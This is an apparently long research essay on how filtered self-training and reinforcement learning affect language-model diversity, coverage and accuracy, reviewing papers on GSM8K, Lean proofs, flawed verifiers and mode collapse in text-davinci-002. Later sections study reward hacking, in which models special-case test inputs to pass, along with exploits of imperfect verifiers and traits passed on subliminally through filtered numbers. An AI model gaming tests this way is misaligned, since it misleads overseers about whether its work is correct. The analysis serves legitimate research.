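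The first alternative was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws fresh samples from the model throughout training and limits how much each update can change it. The other was return-conditioned training, which labels each step of a solution as good or bad, trains the model on both kinds, and prompts it with the good label at test time. In principle this also conditions on success. Given the good label, a model that had learned the labels perfectly would produce the good steps in its data, in their original proportions.

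The table shows results on GSM8K for models that had first trained on human solutions. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Training | 7B greedy accuracy | 7B pass@96 | 13B greedy accuracy | 13B pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
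| PPO | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |
| Return-conditioned | 45% | 73% | 51% | 83% |

Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds, or after four or five when it started from the pretrained model and two worked examples. With that second starting point, expert iteration raised the 13-billion-parameter model's greedy accuracy from 3% to 40%, PPO raised it to 41%, and both reached a pass@96 of 83%. Return-conditioned training did worse because the model apparently never learned what the labels meant. When it chose the label itself, it often wrote the bad label and then continued with valid steps.

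Filtered fine-tuning did about as well as online reinforcement learning on accuracy and coverage. Havrilla and colleagues suggest this is because text generation involves no randomness outside the model's control, which favours imitating successes, and because neither method explored much beyond what the model could already do. They base the second reason partly on how early pass@96 levelled off in training.

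The comparison doesn't isolate any cause of drift, because the two methods differed in too many ways. PPO sampled at a temperature of 0.7 when it started from the human-trained model, and it needed a KL penalty to prevent collapse after more than a hundred updates. Expert iteration sampled at a temperature of 1 and had no penalty. It also removed duplicates, which pushes the model towards an even split between distinct solutions, and kept old solutions, which limits the build-up of sampling noise. Both steps tend to preserve variety, so good coverage after a few such rounds is weak evidence about plain filtering, where each round replaces the data with whatever the latest model got right.

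### Narrowing from ordinary fine-tuning

A side experiment in the same paper is more informative about variety. Havrilla and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on human solutions, once for two passes through the data and once for four. The longer training raised greedy accuracy from 36% to 41% but lowered pass@96 from 76% to 72%. In 96 samples per training problem, the model trained for two passes produced an average of 3.7 distinct correct solutions, compared with 2.9 for the model trained for four.

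This experiment used no filter and no second round, so it isolates the effect of training length on a fixed set of answers. It also shows that much of expert iteration's lead in pass@96 in the table above is due to how long the human-trained model had trained. The lead shrinks from eight points to four against the lightly trained model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trace this kind of narrowing to the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln π(y) that filtered fine-tuning also minimises. Suppose that four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the training text contains the third. One step of training changes their logits in proportion to

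`−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1`

Each alternative loses an amount equal to its own probability, and the trained token gains the total. Li and colleagues object that this penalises good alternatives along with bad ones. For example, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" would also be a good completion. They also object that the transfer stops only when the trained token has all the probability.

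The second objection depends on the data. If the training set has three copies of A for every B, the transfer of probability stops when A is three times as likely as B. The model approaches certainty only when the set contains a single continuation. I would therefore blame the combination of this loss with few answers per prompt and long training, rather than the loss alone. That combination is common in filtered self-training, especially on hard problems with only one or two accepted answers.

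Their remedy, GEM, takes more from the strongest competitors and less from the rare ones. In place of each alternative's probability f, the update uses a sharpened version q, which is proportional to f^(1/β). With β = 0.7, the setting in their main experiments, the four changes become

`−0.46, −0.31, +0.83, −0.06`

The rarest token now loses 0.06 instead of 0.10. In the simplest version, with β = 0, only the most likely wrong token loses anything, and training on a token stops once that token is the most likely.

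Li and colleagues prove that when the data distribution p gives every token some probability, the ideal GEM model is proportional to p^β, which is flatter than p. The ideal GEM model therefore differs from the posterior. If the accepted answers contain A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, and one token decides between them, the ideal model with β = 0.7 produces them in the ratio 2.2 to 1. This flattening could be useful after sampling at a low temperature, because β = 0.7 would exactly undo the effect of a temperature of 0.7 on that ratio.

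To test GEM, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta model, on chat replies written by GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. They kept the data fixed and changed the loss:

| Training method | Entropy of outputs | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 32.7% | 75.5% |
| GEM | 0.76 | 32.6% | 82.5% |

Two common ways to limit overfitting hardly helped. Weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, left entropy at 0.41 and raised pass@100 to 76.6%. Adding random noise to the inputs gave an entropy of 0.43 and a pass@100 of 75.6%. GEM also preserved more of the model's other abilities. On six general benchmarks, the average score fell by 0.3 points after GEM and by 1.5 after cross-entropy training.

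This is good evidence that the form of the loss affects variety, because one-attempt accuracy was almost identical. It's less clear what this implies for filtered self-training, because the replies came from other models. The ideal result of training was therefore a mixture of those models' habits rather than the base model conditioned on success. Entropy over all outputs also includes variety among wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest using GEM to produce varied samples for a model to learn from, but leave this to future work.

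### Coverage of formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues looked for a training method that keeps coverage when every accepted answer is certain to be valid. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs, and used 10,000 problems known to be solvable, keeping 200 of them for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used four attempted proofs for each of 128 problems, and the reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise.

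Their method, α-DPG, applies f-DPG to the range of divergences from forward KL (α = 0) to reverse KL (α = 1). With u again standing for the ratio of a proof's posterior probability to its current one, each proof earns

`reward = u^(1 − α) − 1`

The reward is capped at 10, and a wrong proof always gets −1. The tilted model illustrates the effect of α. It gives A with probability 0.95 instead of 0.75 and B with probability 0.05 instead of 0.25, so u is 0.79 for A and 5 for B. With α = 0, the rewards are −0.21 for A and +4 for B, which strongly favours B, the neglected answer. With α = 0.25, they are −0.16 and +2.3. With α = 0.999, both are within 0.002 of zero, so the method rewards correct answers almost equally whatever their current share. It is then practically REINFORCE, with nothing to restore the original ratio of A to B.

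The next table shows the results on the 200 test problems. A tactic is a command that breaks a goal in a proof into simpler ones. Tactic variety is the probability that two randomly chosen tactics differ.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 0.79 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 0.56 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 0.78 |
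| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 0.69 |
| Training on pass@k itself | 55.9% | 87.5% | 0.79 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 0.78 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 0.78 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 0.74 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 0.55 |

GRPO without a penalty did far better than the original model with one attempt per problem, but the original model overtook it by about 16 attempts. Many problems that the original model solved less than 80% of the time became easy, while others became unsolvable, with no success in 256 attempts. Training with α = 0.999 had the same effect. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easy, and only three became unsolvable.

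The model with α = 0.25 had the best coverage, but its lead over the original model could easily be chance. Kruszewski and colleagues drew 256 proofs per problem, so pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one accepted proof, and each problem counts for half a percentage point. The model with α = 0.25 solved 177 problems and the original model solved 173. Two nearly identical settings, α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, differed by nine problems, scoring 86.0% and 81.5%.

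It is better established that coverage falls without a penalty. The model trained with GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the original model. Two related algorithms, RLOO and GPG, also ended at 81% or 82%, although a third, ReMax, reached 84.5%.

Tactic variety is the same kind of measure as H, the probability that two correct answers differ, but it is a poorer test of drift. Kruszewski and colleagues computed it over all 256 attempts at each problem and don't describe excluding the failures. Removing wrong proofs would by itself make the tactics less varied, so some of the fall from 0.79 to 0.56 may be the narrowing that conditioning implies. On one problem they examined, GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 attempts, and that proof was already very likely under the original model.

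### Whether the divergence causes the loss

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target distribution is sound and that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approach it. Their results across the range of α partly support this. Every version of α-DPG used the same target posterior and the same training settings apart from α, and coverage was lower near the reverse-KL end. So the choice of divergence affects coverage in a short training run.

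The GRPO result is weaker support because that run had no KL penalty, so it had no target that preserves the original proportions. The run differs from α-DPG in both its target and its divergence.

The run with a penalty of 0.1 is a fairer test because it minimises reverse KL to the tilted base model, which is calibrated to the posterior. Its pass@1, pass@256 and tactic variety were all close to those of the α = 0 run, which uses forward KL. This suggests that reverse KL alone is not enough to destroy diversity. Relatedly, Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that in language models both directions of KL lead to the same solution when they are estimated properly.

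Another possible explanation is that the runs with good coverage changed the model less. The penalised run ended with a pass@1 of 60.7%, although its target is correct nearly all the time on problems like these, and the low-α runs stopped at about 62%. An earlier GRPO checkpoint with a pass@1 of 62% might also have kept most of its coverage. Comparing it with α = 0.25 would separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of changing the model less. The existing results at similar accuracy are mixed. Among runs with a pass@1 close to 70%, pass@256 was 86.0% for α = 0.96, 84.5% for ReMax, 81.5% for α = 0.97 and 81.0% for GRPO.

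Kruszewski and colleagues recognise that a divergence could change either the route that training takes or the best model that a limited network can reach. To tell these apart, they propose starting at a low α and raising it during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the route would be responsible for the difference. They haven't run this experiment.

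The way they estimate the pass rate Z also weakens the correction towards the posterior. They average p0(y)/π(y) over the same four proofs they train on, counting failures as zero. If only one proof passes, the estimate of Z is a quarter of that proof's ratio, so u is exactly 4 whether the current model gives the proof too much probability or too little. The method can correct the proportions only when at least two proofs of the same problem pass, so on hard problems it mostly rewards any success, much as GRPO does. Estimating Z in advance from a larger sample avoids this, although it made no clear difference to the results.

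Kruszewski and colleagues compare their method only with reinforcement-learning algorithms, not with filtered fine-tuning. The α = 0 run is the most similar to filtered fine-tuning, but it used fresh samples at every step instead of a fixed set. The Lean experiment therefore shows that training towards the posterior can preserve coverage, but not that ordinary filtered fine-tuning does so, whether over one round or several.

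### Giving hard problems more weight

Low-α training also weights hard problems differently from GRPO, which could explain its better coverage without any change in the relative probabilities of correct proofs. One part of forward KL depends only on the success rate, and reducing that part means raising the log pass rate, which favours hard problems. A method could therefore ignore the relative probabilities of correct proofs and still keep the model able to solve hard problems.

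*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests MaxRL, a method that averages each problem's update over its successful samples. Apart from a term that reduces noise, MaxRL amounts to filtered self-training with extremely short rounds. Tajwar and colleagues compared it with GRPO and RLOO, which use the same kind of samples but scale the rewards differently, so the experiments isolate the effect of how training weights easy and hard problems.

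One experiment used a million computer-generated mazes, many with several valid routes, and a small network with about 3 million parameters. No maze appeared twice in training, so the network could not rely on memorising individual mazes. At every k, MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

After training with GRPO or RLOO, pass@k was almost equal to pass@1, so the success rate on nearly every maze must have been close to 0 or 1. This would happen if the network always drew the same route through a given maze, but also if it switched between several correct routes on the mazes it could solve. After training with MaxRL, pass@k stayed well above pass@1, so the network still solved some mazes only some of the time.

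In the second experiment, they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters, on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below the original model's. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. Its pass@k stayed above the original model's for much of the run. The drop in pass@k under GRPO and RLOO resembles what Havrilla and colleagues saw with human solutions, where longer training on the same problems reduced coverage. Here the samples were always new, so fresh samples alone evidently don't prevent the loss.

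Tajwar and colleagues then trained two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1, and had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same coverage as GRPO, assuming a perfect test to pick out the correct ones. It also produced at least one correct answer to a larger share of the problems during training.

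A developer can therefore prevent much of the loss of coverage by changing only the weights of the problems. This makes the Lean results harder to explain, because α = 0 and MaxRL both favour problems with low success rates. That weighting can't fully explain the results, since GRPO with a KL penalty also kept its coverage in the Lean experiment without it.

The weighting does not help preserve the ratio of A to B. D'Aliberti and colleagues proved that, on a single prompt without shared parameters, MaxRL follows the same average path as the version of GRPO in the Lean experiment. A model trained with MaxRL can therefore have better pass@k than its base model on every benchmark while the ratio of A to B drifts as far as it would under GRPO.

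## Experiments with flawed filters and altered prompts

Lean accepts only valid proofs, but most success tests are sometimes wrong. A program can pass every test case and still be incorrect, and bad reasoning can lead to the right number. Developers also sometimes generate answers with one prompt and train on them with another. Conditioning still predicts what the model should become in both cases, but the target is no longer the base model conditioned on real success.

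### What a flawed test selects

Suppose that C, a wrong answer in the running example, always passes the test. The base model gives C with probability 0.05, so the pass rate is 0.45 instead of 0.40. Dividing each passing answer's probability by 0.45 gives posterior probabilities of 0.67 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.11 for C. The odds of A to C stay at 6 to 1. The model's pass rate rises to 100%, but its true success rate rises only from 40% to 89%. Further perfect rounds change nothing, because all three answers always pass.

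A filter's precision, the share of its accepted answers that are correct, limits what filtering can achieve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses this limit to measure how much a language model judge can improve another model's answers through rejection sampling.

A wrong answer gains on the right ones only if it passes more often than they do. If a judge rejects 10% of right answers at random in every round but always accepts the wrong answer C, C overtakes the right answers A and B combined at round 20. If the judge accepts C half the time and always accepts A and B, C's share falls to 1.5% after three rounds.

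With small samples, C can also become the only answer left through random drift. The chance of this equals C's starting share, so a model that copied its samples exactly would end up always giving C, and never a right answer, on one such prompt in nine. The average error across all such prompts would still be 11%.

Hard prompts suffer most from a flawed test. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

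`(1 − α) · ε / (α + (1 − α) · ε)`

Here α is the model's true success rate and ε is the test's false-positive rate, the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. The formula assumes that every right answer passes. If ε is 5%, wrong answers make up 7% of accepted answers when α is 40%, but 49% when α is 5% and 83% when α is 1%.

Keeping only new answers can make this worse. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, shows that false finds can make up most of the new additions to a collection as valid new finds become rare. Suppose half of all samples are invalid and the test accepts 1% of them. If 10% of samples are valid and new, about 5% of the additions are false, but if only 0.1% are valid and new, that share rises to 83%. A developer who removes duplicates could face this problem once the model has found most of the correct solutions.

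### Improvement from a proxy test

A proxy is a test that stands in for the real goal. Russo calculates how much conditioning a single choice on a proxy helps with the goal when all later choices stay the same. Let q(a) be the chance that choice a leads to real success, and let t(a) be the chance that it passes the proxy. V and T are the averages of q and t over the base model's choices.

Conditioning on the proxy multiplies the probability of a by t(a)/T, which raises the real success rate by Cov(q,t)/T. Conditioning on the goal itself would raise it by Var(q)/V. Dividing the first gain by the second gives Russo's result:

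`proxy gain / goal gain = (sharpness of proxy / sharpness of goal) × correlation`

Sharpness is the standard deviation of the chance of passing, divided by its average. The correlation is between q(a) and t(a).

Over one round, conditioning on a proxy can raise real success more than conditioning on success does, if the proxy separates good actions from bad ones more clearly. The agent whose two buttons work 60% and 20% of the time goes from a success rate of 0.40 to 0.50 when it conditions on success. Conditioning on a proxy that passes 90% of the time for the better button and 10% for the worse one raises real success to 0.56. If the two pass rates were swapped, the correlation between pass rate and success rate would be −1, and real success would fall to 0.24.

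No proxy can do better than the goal for a language model's whole answers, because conditioning on the goal already gives a success rate of 100%. In the example with C, the relative sharpness and the correlation are both about 0.90. Their product is 0.81, which is roughly the fraction of the possible gain that the flawed test delivers (0.49 out of 0.60).

Russo's bandit, with one reliable arm and 99 volatile ones, shows how the threshold affects both factors. Choosing an arm at random earns 0.504 on average. Calculated from his distributions, the average rises to 0.507 after one round of conditioning on the reward itself, and to 0.512 after one round with a threshold of 0.8. The threshold helps because it separates the good arm from the others more sharply than average reward does.

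A threshold of 0.99 favours the arms with the most variable rewards, and average reward drops to 0.501, below its starting value. A developer who keeps only the answers that an erratic judge marks as near-perfect runs the same risk, because the answers with the most variable marks are the most likely to get an exceptional one.

### Training on samples with known errors

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong answers harm filtered self-training. They briefly trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model, on human solutions to APPS programming problems, then sampled solutions from it to build training sets of 1,300 samples each. The sets used the same problems and reference solutions and differed only in the share of samples that passed every test case. The table gives the gain in one-attempt accuracy on 470 unseen problems, averaged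 over 23 training runs per row.

| Share of samples that are correct | Gain in percentage points | Gain if strictly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The wrong samples seem to have contributed nothing, which is better than we would expect from exact conditioning. A model that perfectly fitted the last training set would be right on a quarter of its attempts at those problems. The starting model already solved about 20% of the unseen problems, so a target with 25% accuracy is hardly an improvement, yet training on that set produced a quarter of the full gain.

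Zhou and colleagues trained a model on solutions that passed at least half of the test cases but never all of them. A model that fit this data perfectly would never solve a training problem, yet accuracy on unseen problems rose by 2.1 points. Light training on nearly correct programs evidently helps. Conditioning describes the target for each training prompt, so it can't be used to predict how training will affect the model's answers to other prompts.

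The conditioning account better predicts the effect of false negatives, which are correct answers that the test rejects. Rejecting correct answers at random lowers the pass rate but leaves the posterior unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem and kept the size of the training set fixed, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training samples with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. A test that always rejected method B would remove B from the posterior, but an accuracy score might not reveal the loss.

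The two kinds of error have different effects in reinforcement learning, where a rejected answer is penalised instead of left out. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO and corrupted a quarter of the verdicts in one direction at a time. Rejecting correct answers lowered the model's true success rate during training from 70% to 61%. It also seemed to hurt accuracy on unseen problems more than accepting wrong answers did, but that difference could be due to chance.

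A test that accepts nearly everything should leave the model nearly unchanged. Zhou and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-14B writing complete projects for the Godot game engine. A lenient test accepted 887 of 888 projects, only 73 of which launched without errors. After one round with the lenient test, 8.6% of the model's projects for unfamiliar kinds of game launched cleanly, compared with 8.8% before. One round with the launch test raised this to 13.6%, and three rounds raised it to 42.2%. They ran repeated rounds only with strict tests, so the experiment doesn't show how false positives affect the model over several rounds.

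### Errors that the judge cannot see

A model trained perfectly against a fixed test makes only errors that the test doesn't detect, so scores from that test won't reflect any of them.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a related failure in a different kind of loop. A 7-billion-parameter model answered grade-school mathematics questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers without seeing the solutions. A stronger model replaced the rejected answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model then trained on the replacements. Over several rounds, the error rate of the delivered answers was about 3% based on the judge's verdicts, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can miss errors, but weak evidence about how errors develop under filtering, because it was a single training run and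 the model learned from a stronger model's corrections instead of its own accepted answers.

Their measurements of the judge are more useful here because they require no training. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Stronger models make more convincing mistakes, so a developer can't assume that a judge's false-positive rate will stay constant as the model improves.

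On harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was wrong 39% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 42% of its wrong answers. At least 21% of the accepted answers were wrong, so filtered self-training with this judge would train toward a model with at least that error rate. GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, so about 4% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

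GPT-4.1 also rejected many correct answers. Rajput and colleagues treat this as a serious problem because each rejection in their system triggers a call to an expensive model. In filtered self-training, a rejection only requires drawing another sample, so a strict judge is often worth using. However, such a judge may reject correct reasoning because it looks unusual, which would make rare methods rarer.

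*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, too, reward can rise while a growing share of answers exploit the test. It proves that these answers cannot be identified from the training record, even one that includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, because the same record could have resulted if different answers had been right. With fixed samples from the base model, conditioning predicts no growth in the ratio of exploits to right answers. But drawing new samples after every step favours whichever accepted answer is already most common, so an exploit that starts out more common than the right answers would increase its lead.

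### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The usual test for mathematics problems compares only the model's final answer with the correct one. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to recheck solutions that their verifier had accepted, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one that passed and one that failed.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
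|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% false | 35% false | 49% false |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The error share rises with difficulty, as the formula predicts. The language models found at most about half as many errors as the experts did, so adding one as a second filter would have left many errors in place.

Drawing more samples for a given prompt doesn't change the share of its accepted answers that are wrong, but it brings harder prompts into the training set, and a larger share of their accepted answers are wrong. Rao and colleagues tested the effect with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from two samples per problem to 16 tripled the number of training pairs but lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 21.7% to 20.7%.

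They attribute the decline partly to lucky guesses. But they also prove that learning from rarer successes requires a larger change to the model, even if the test is perfect, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faulty reasoning. Zhou and colleagues better isolate the effect of test quality. When they drew four times as many samples per problem but kept the number of training examples the same, accuracy rose by 1.6 points if solutions had to pass every test case, but did not measurably rise if passing half was enough.

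Rao and colleagues also propose a way to check reasoning that a model writes after seeing the answer, as in STaR's rationalization. If two attempts at a problem fail, they show the model a failed attempt and the right answer, and ask for a correction. They then remove the final answer from the correction and let the model complete it. If the model doesn't reach the right answer from the reasoning alone, they discard the correction. This should catch reasoning unconnected to its final answer. With these corrections, the Llama model's average score was 22.2%.

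### Acceptable answers from an altered prompt

A model can also get worse when every training answer is acceptable. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of them wrong. A hack was a program that treated a particular input as a special case to pass.

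In one experiment, researchers generated solutions with an extra instruction that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. 28% of these solutions were hacks. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, selected ones that a language model judged not to be hacks, then checked the set by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 solutions without the extra instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction in the prompt during training, hacking decreased.

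Conditioning explains part of this. Write h for the extra instruction. The training samples follow

`p0(y|x,h) · v(x,y) / Z(x,h)`

and training assigns them to the plain prompt x. The target is therefore the posterior of the altered prompt, and its reasoning differs from what the model would normally write. Half of the training solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The filter couldn't remove this difference, because it examined only the final program.

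But the target contains no hacks. A model that matched it exactly would never hack, so conditioning on the altered prompt predicts the opposite of the main result. The main result probably occurred because the network learned the style of reasoning faster than it learned to refrain from hacking afterward.

Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those, for a hacking rate of 5%. After training on hack-free samples, it might think about passing the tests in 40% of its answers and hack in 30% of those, which would raise the hacking rate to 12%. With enough further training, the rate would fall to zero on the training problems, but nobody has reported running the experiment for longer to check.

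Results from other models fit this account. Azarbal and colleagues trained three more OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. If a model already reasons about the tests, training adds less of that habit, so the absence of hacking in the solutions has more effect. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in place.

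One reader suggested that the filter had left only problems that were hard to hack, where talking about tests would be the closest thing to hacking. But with ten attempts per problem and a hacking rate of 28%, most problems should have yielded at least one honest solution. A more serious gap is that Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the programs without the reasoning, a test that would show directly whether the reasoning causes the effect. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

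### Traits carried by filtered numbers

A person can see the influence of the altered prompt by reading the reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in several variations. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest, without the instruction about cats. Some students then named the cat as their favourite animal much more often than before.

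The accepted sequences follow the posterior of the altered prompt, including any slight preference for certain digits that the instruction caused. An exact fit would therefore reproduce the teacher's digits, but it would not determine how the model answers a question about pets, because the posterior covers only responses to the number prompt.

One could extend the conditioning account by treating the training sequences as evidence about which instruction the model is following. If each sequence were on average 0.001 nats more probable under the cat instruction, 10,000 sequences would provide 10 nats of evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of that instruction by about 22,000. A model that updated this way would also answer other questions like a cat lover.

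Nief and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation. They mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The numbers contained the same evidence each time, so the effect must depend on how the network fits them.

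The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One group of Qwen students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model, with a system prompt that said they were ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, up to 98% of their answers mentioned a wolf, compared with 9% for the original model. Under Qwen's usual prompt, less than 1% of the students' answers did. The extended account is consistent with this, because the students saw the numbers only with the ChatGPT prompt, but it cannot explain the dependence on rank.

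Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but their conclusion covers only the open models they could examine. Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Azarbal and colleagues considered whether a hidden signal of this kind could explain the increase in hacking. They expected that such a signal would not transfer to a different base model, so the higher hacking rates in all the other models suggest that the readable reasoning was at least part of the cause. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions, so a hidden signal may have contributed there.

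## Observations of released models and the dispute they started

The argument about filtering and variety began before most of these experiments, with observations of a released model. In November 2022 a researcher writing as janus, then at the AI-safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences and trains the language model to score well on it. Within weeks janus learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly, which is a form of filtered self-training.

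### The case of text-davinci-002

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1. It replied that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on the next token. The replies from davinci, an older OpenAI model without instruction training, varied much more. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number sometimes changed, but that number usually had a probability between about 10% and 70%.

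Conditioning on a high rating can't easily explain this. Suppose the base model gives all 101 integers the same probability. Conditioning would raise the probability of 97 to 10% only if raters accepted it 11 times as often as any other number, and to 70% only if they accepted it about 230 times as often. Raters have no obvious reason to favor 97 that strongly.

janus also argued that the change was not just a lower effective temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense, although they kept to the same template until then. The first result is weak evidence, because a token with 99% probability and a single rival would still have 96% at a temperature of 1.4. A stronger argument is that the model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. Temperature never changes a ranking, and neither does conditioning on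 a test that every number passes. But davinci was the wrong model for this comparison. Readers later pointed out that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002.

In another experiment, janus edited a reply partway through and let the model continue. The model usually adapted to the edit for a sentence or two and then returned to almost the same conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors and didn't find corresponding ones in the base model even at low temperatures.

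janus added a correction at the top of the post, citing "evidence from multiple credible sources" that the model "was not trained with RLHF". janus left the observations unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF" wherever the post described how this model was trained. janus repeated the correction in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and noted that many other people had made the same assumption.

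OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), made the mistake easy. The main text described RLHF and introduced the resulting InstructGPT models as the new default for customers, but a footnote added that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI described that method months later in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises. OpenAI called the method FeedME and defined it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The later text-davinci-003 did use reinforcement learning, with PPO and a reward model.

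People still disagree about whether OpenAI misled its readers. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* calls it a clear case of lying. One reply holds that OpenAI told no explicit lie but did little as an organisation to clear up the confusion. The footnote supports the reply's claim that there was no explicit lie, though few readers would have learned from it that the customer models weren't RLHF models.

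FeedME differs from the simplest form of filtered self-training. Jan Leike, an author of OpenAI's announcement, told one reader that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore have reproduced a blend of those models' top-rated answers and the human demonstrations. If one of the earlier models already preferred 97, text-davinci-002 could have learned the preference by accurately imitating that model's answers.

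### Comparing it with a model trained by reinforcement learning

The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a rough comparison between the two kinds of training. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, another Conjecture researcher gave the same prompts to the base model code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 didn't appear in text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the other two.

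The same post weakened another of janus's examples. janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, and the narrator kept leaving early. The narrator also left early in six of the first ten attempts with the older davinci. However, those attempts used a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely ending with any model.

The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that RLHF includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The post also infers that samples from RLHF models probably weren't the source of the collapse, because text-davinci-003 hadn't collapsed. This doesn't follow, because text-davinci-003 came out later than the models that supplied the samples, so its behaviour is weak evidence about theirs.

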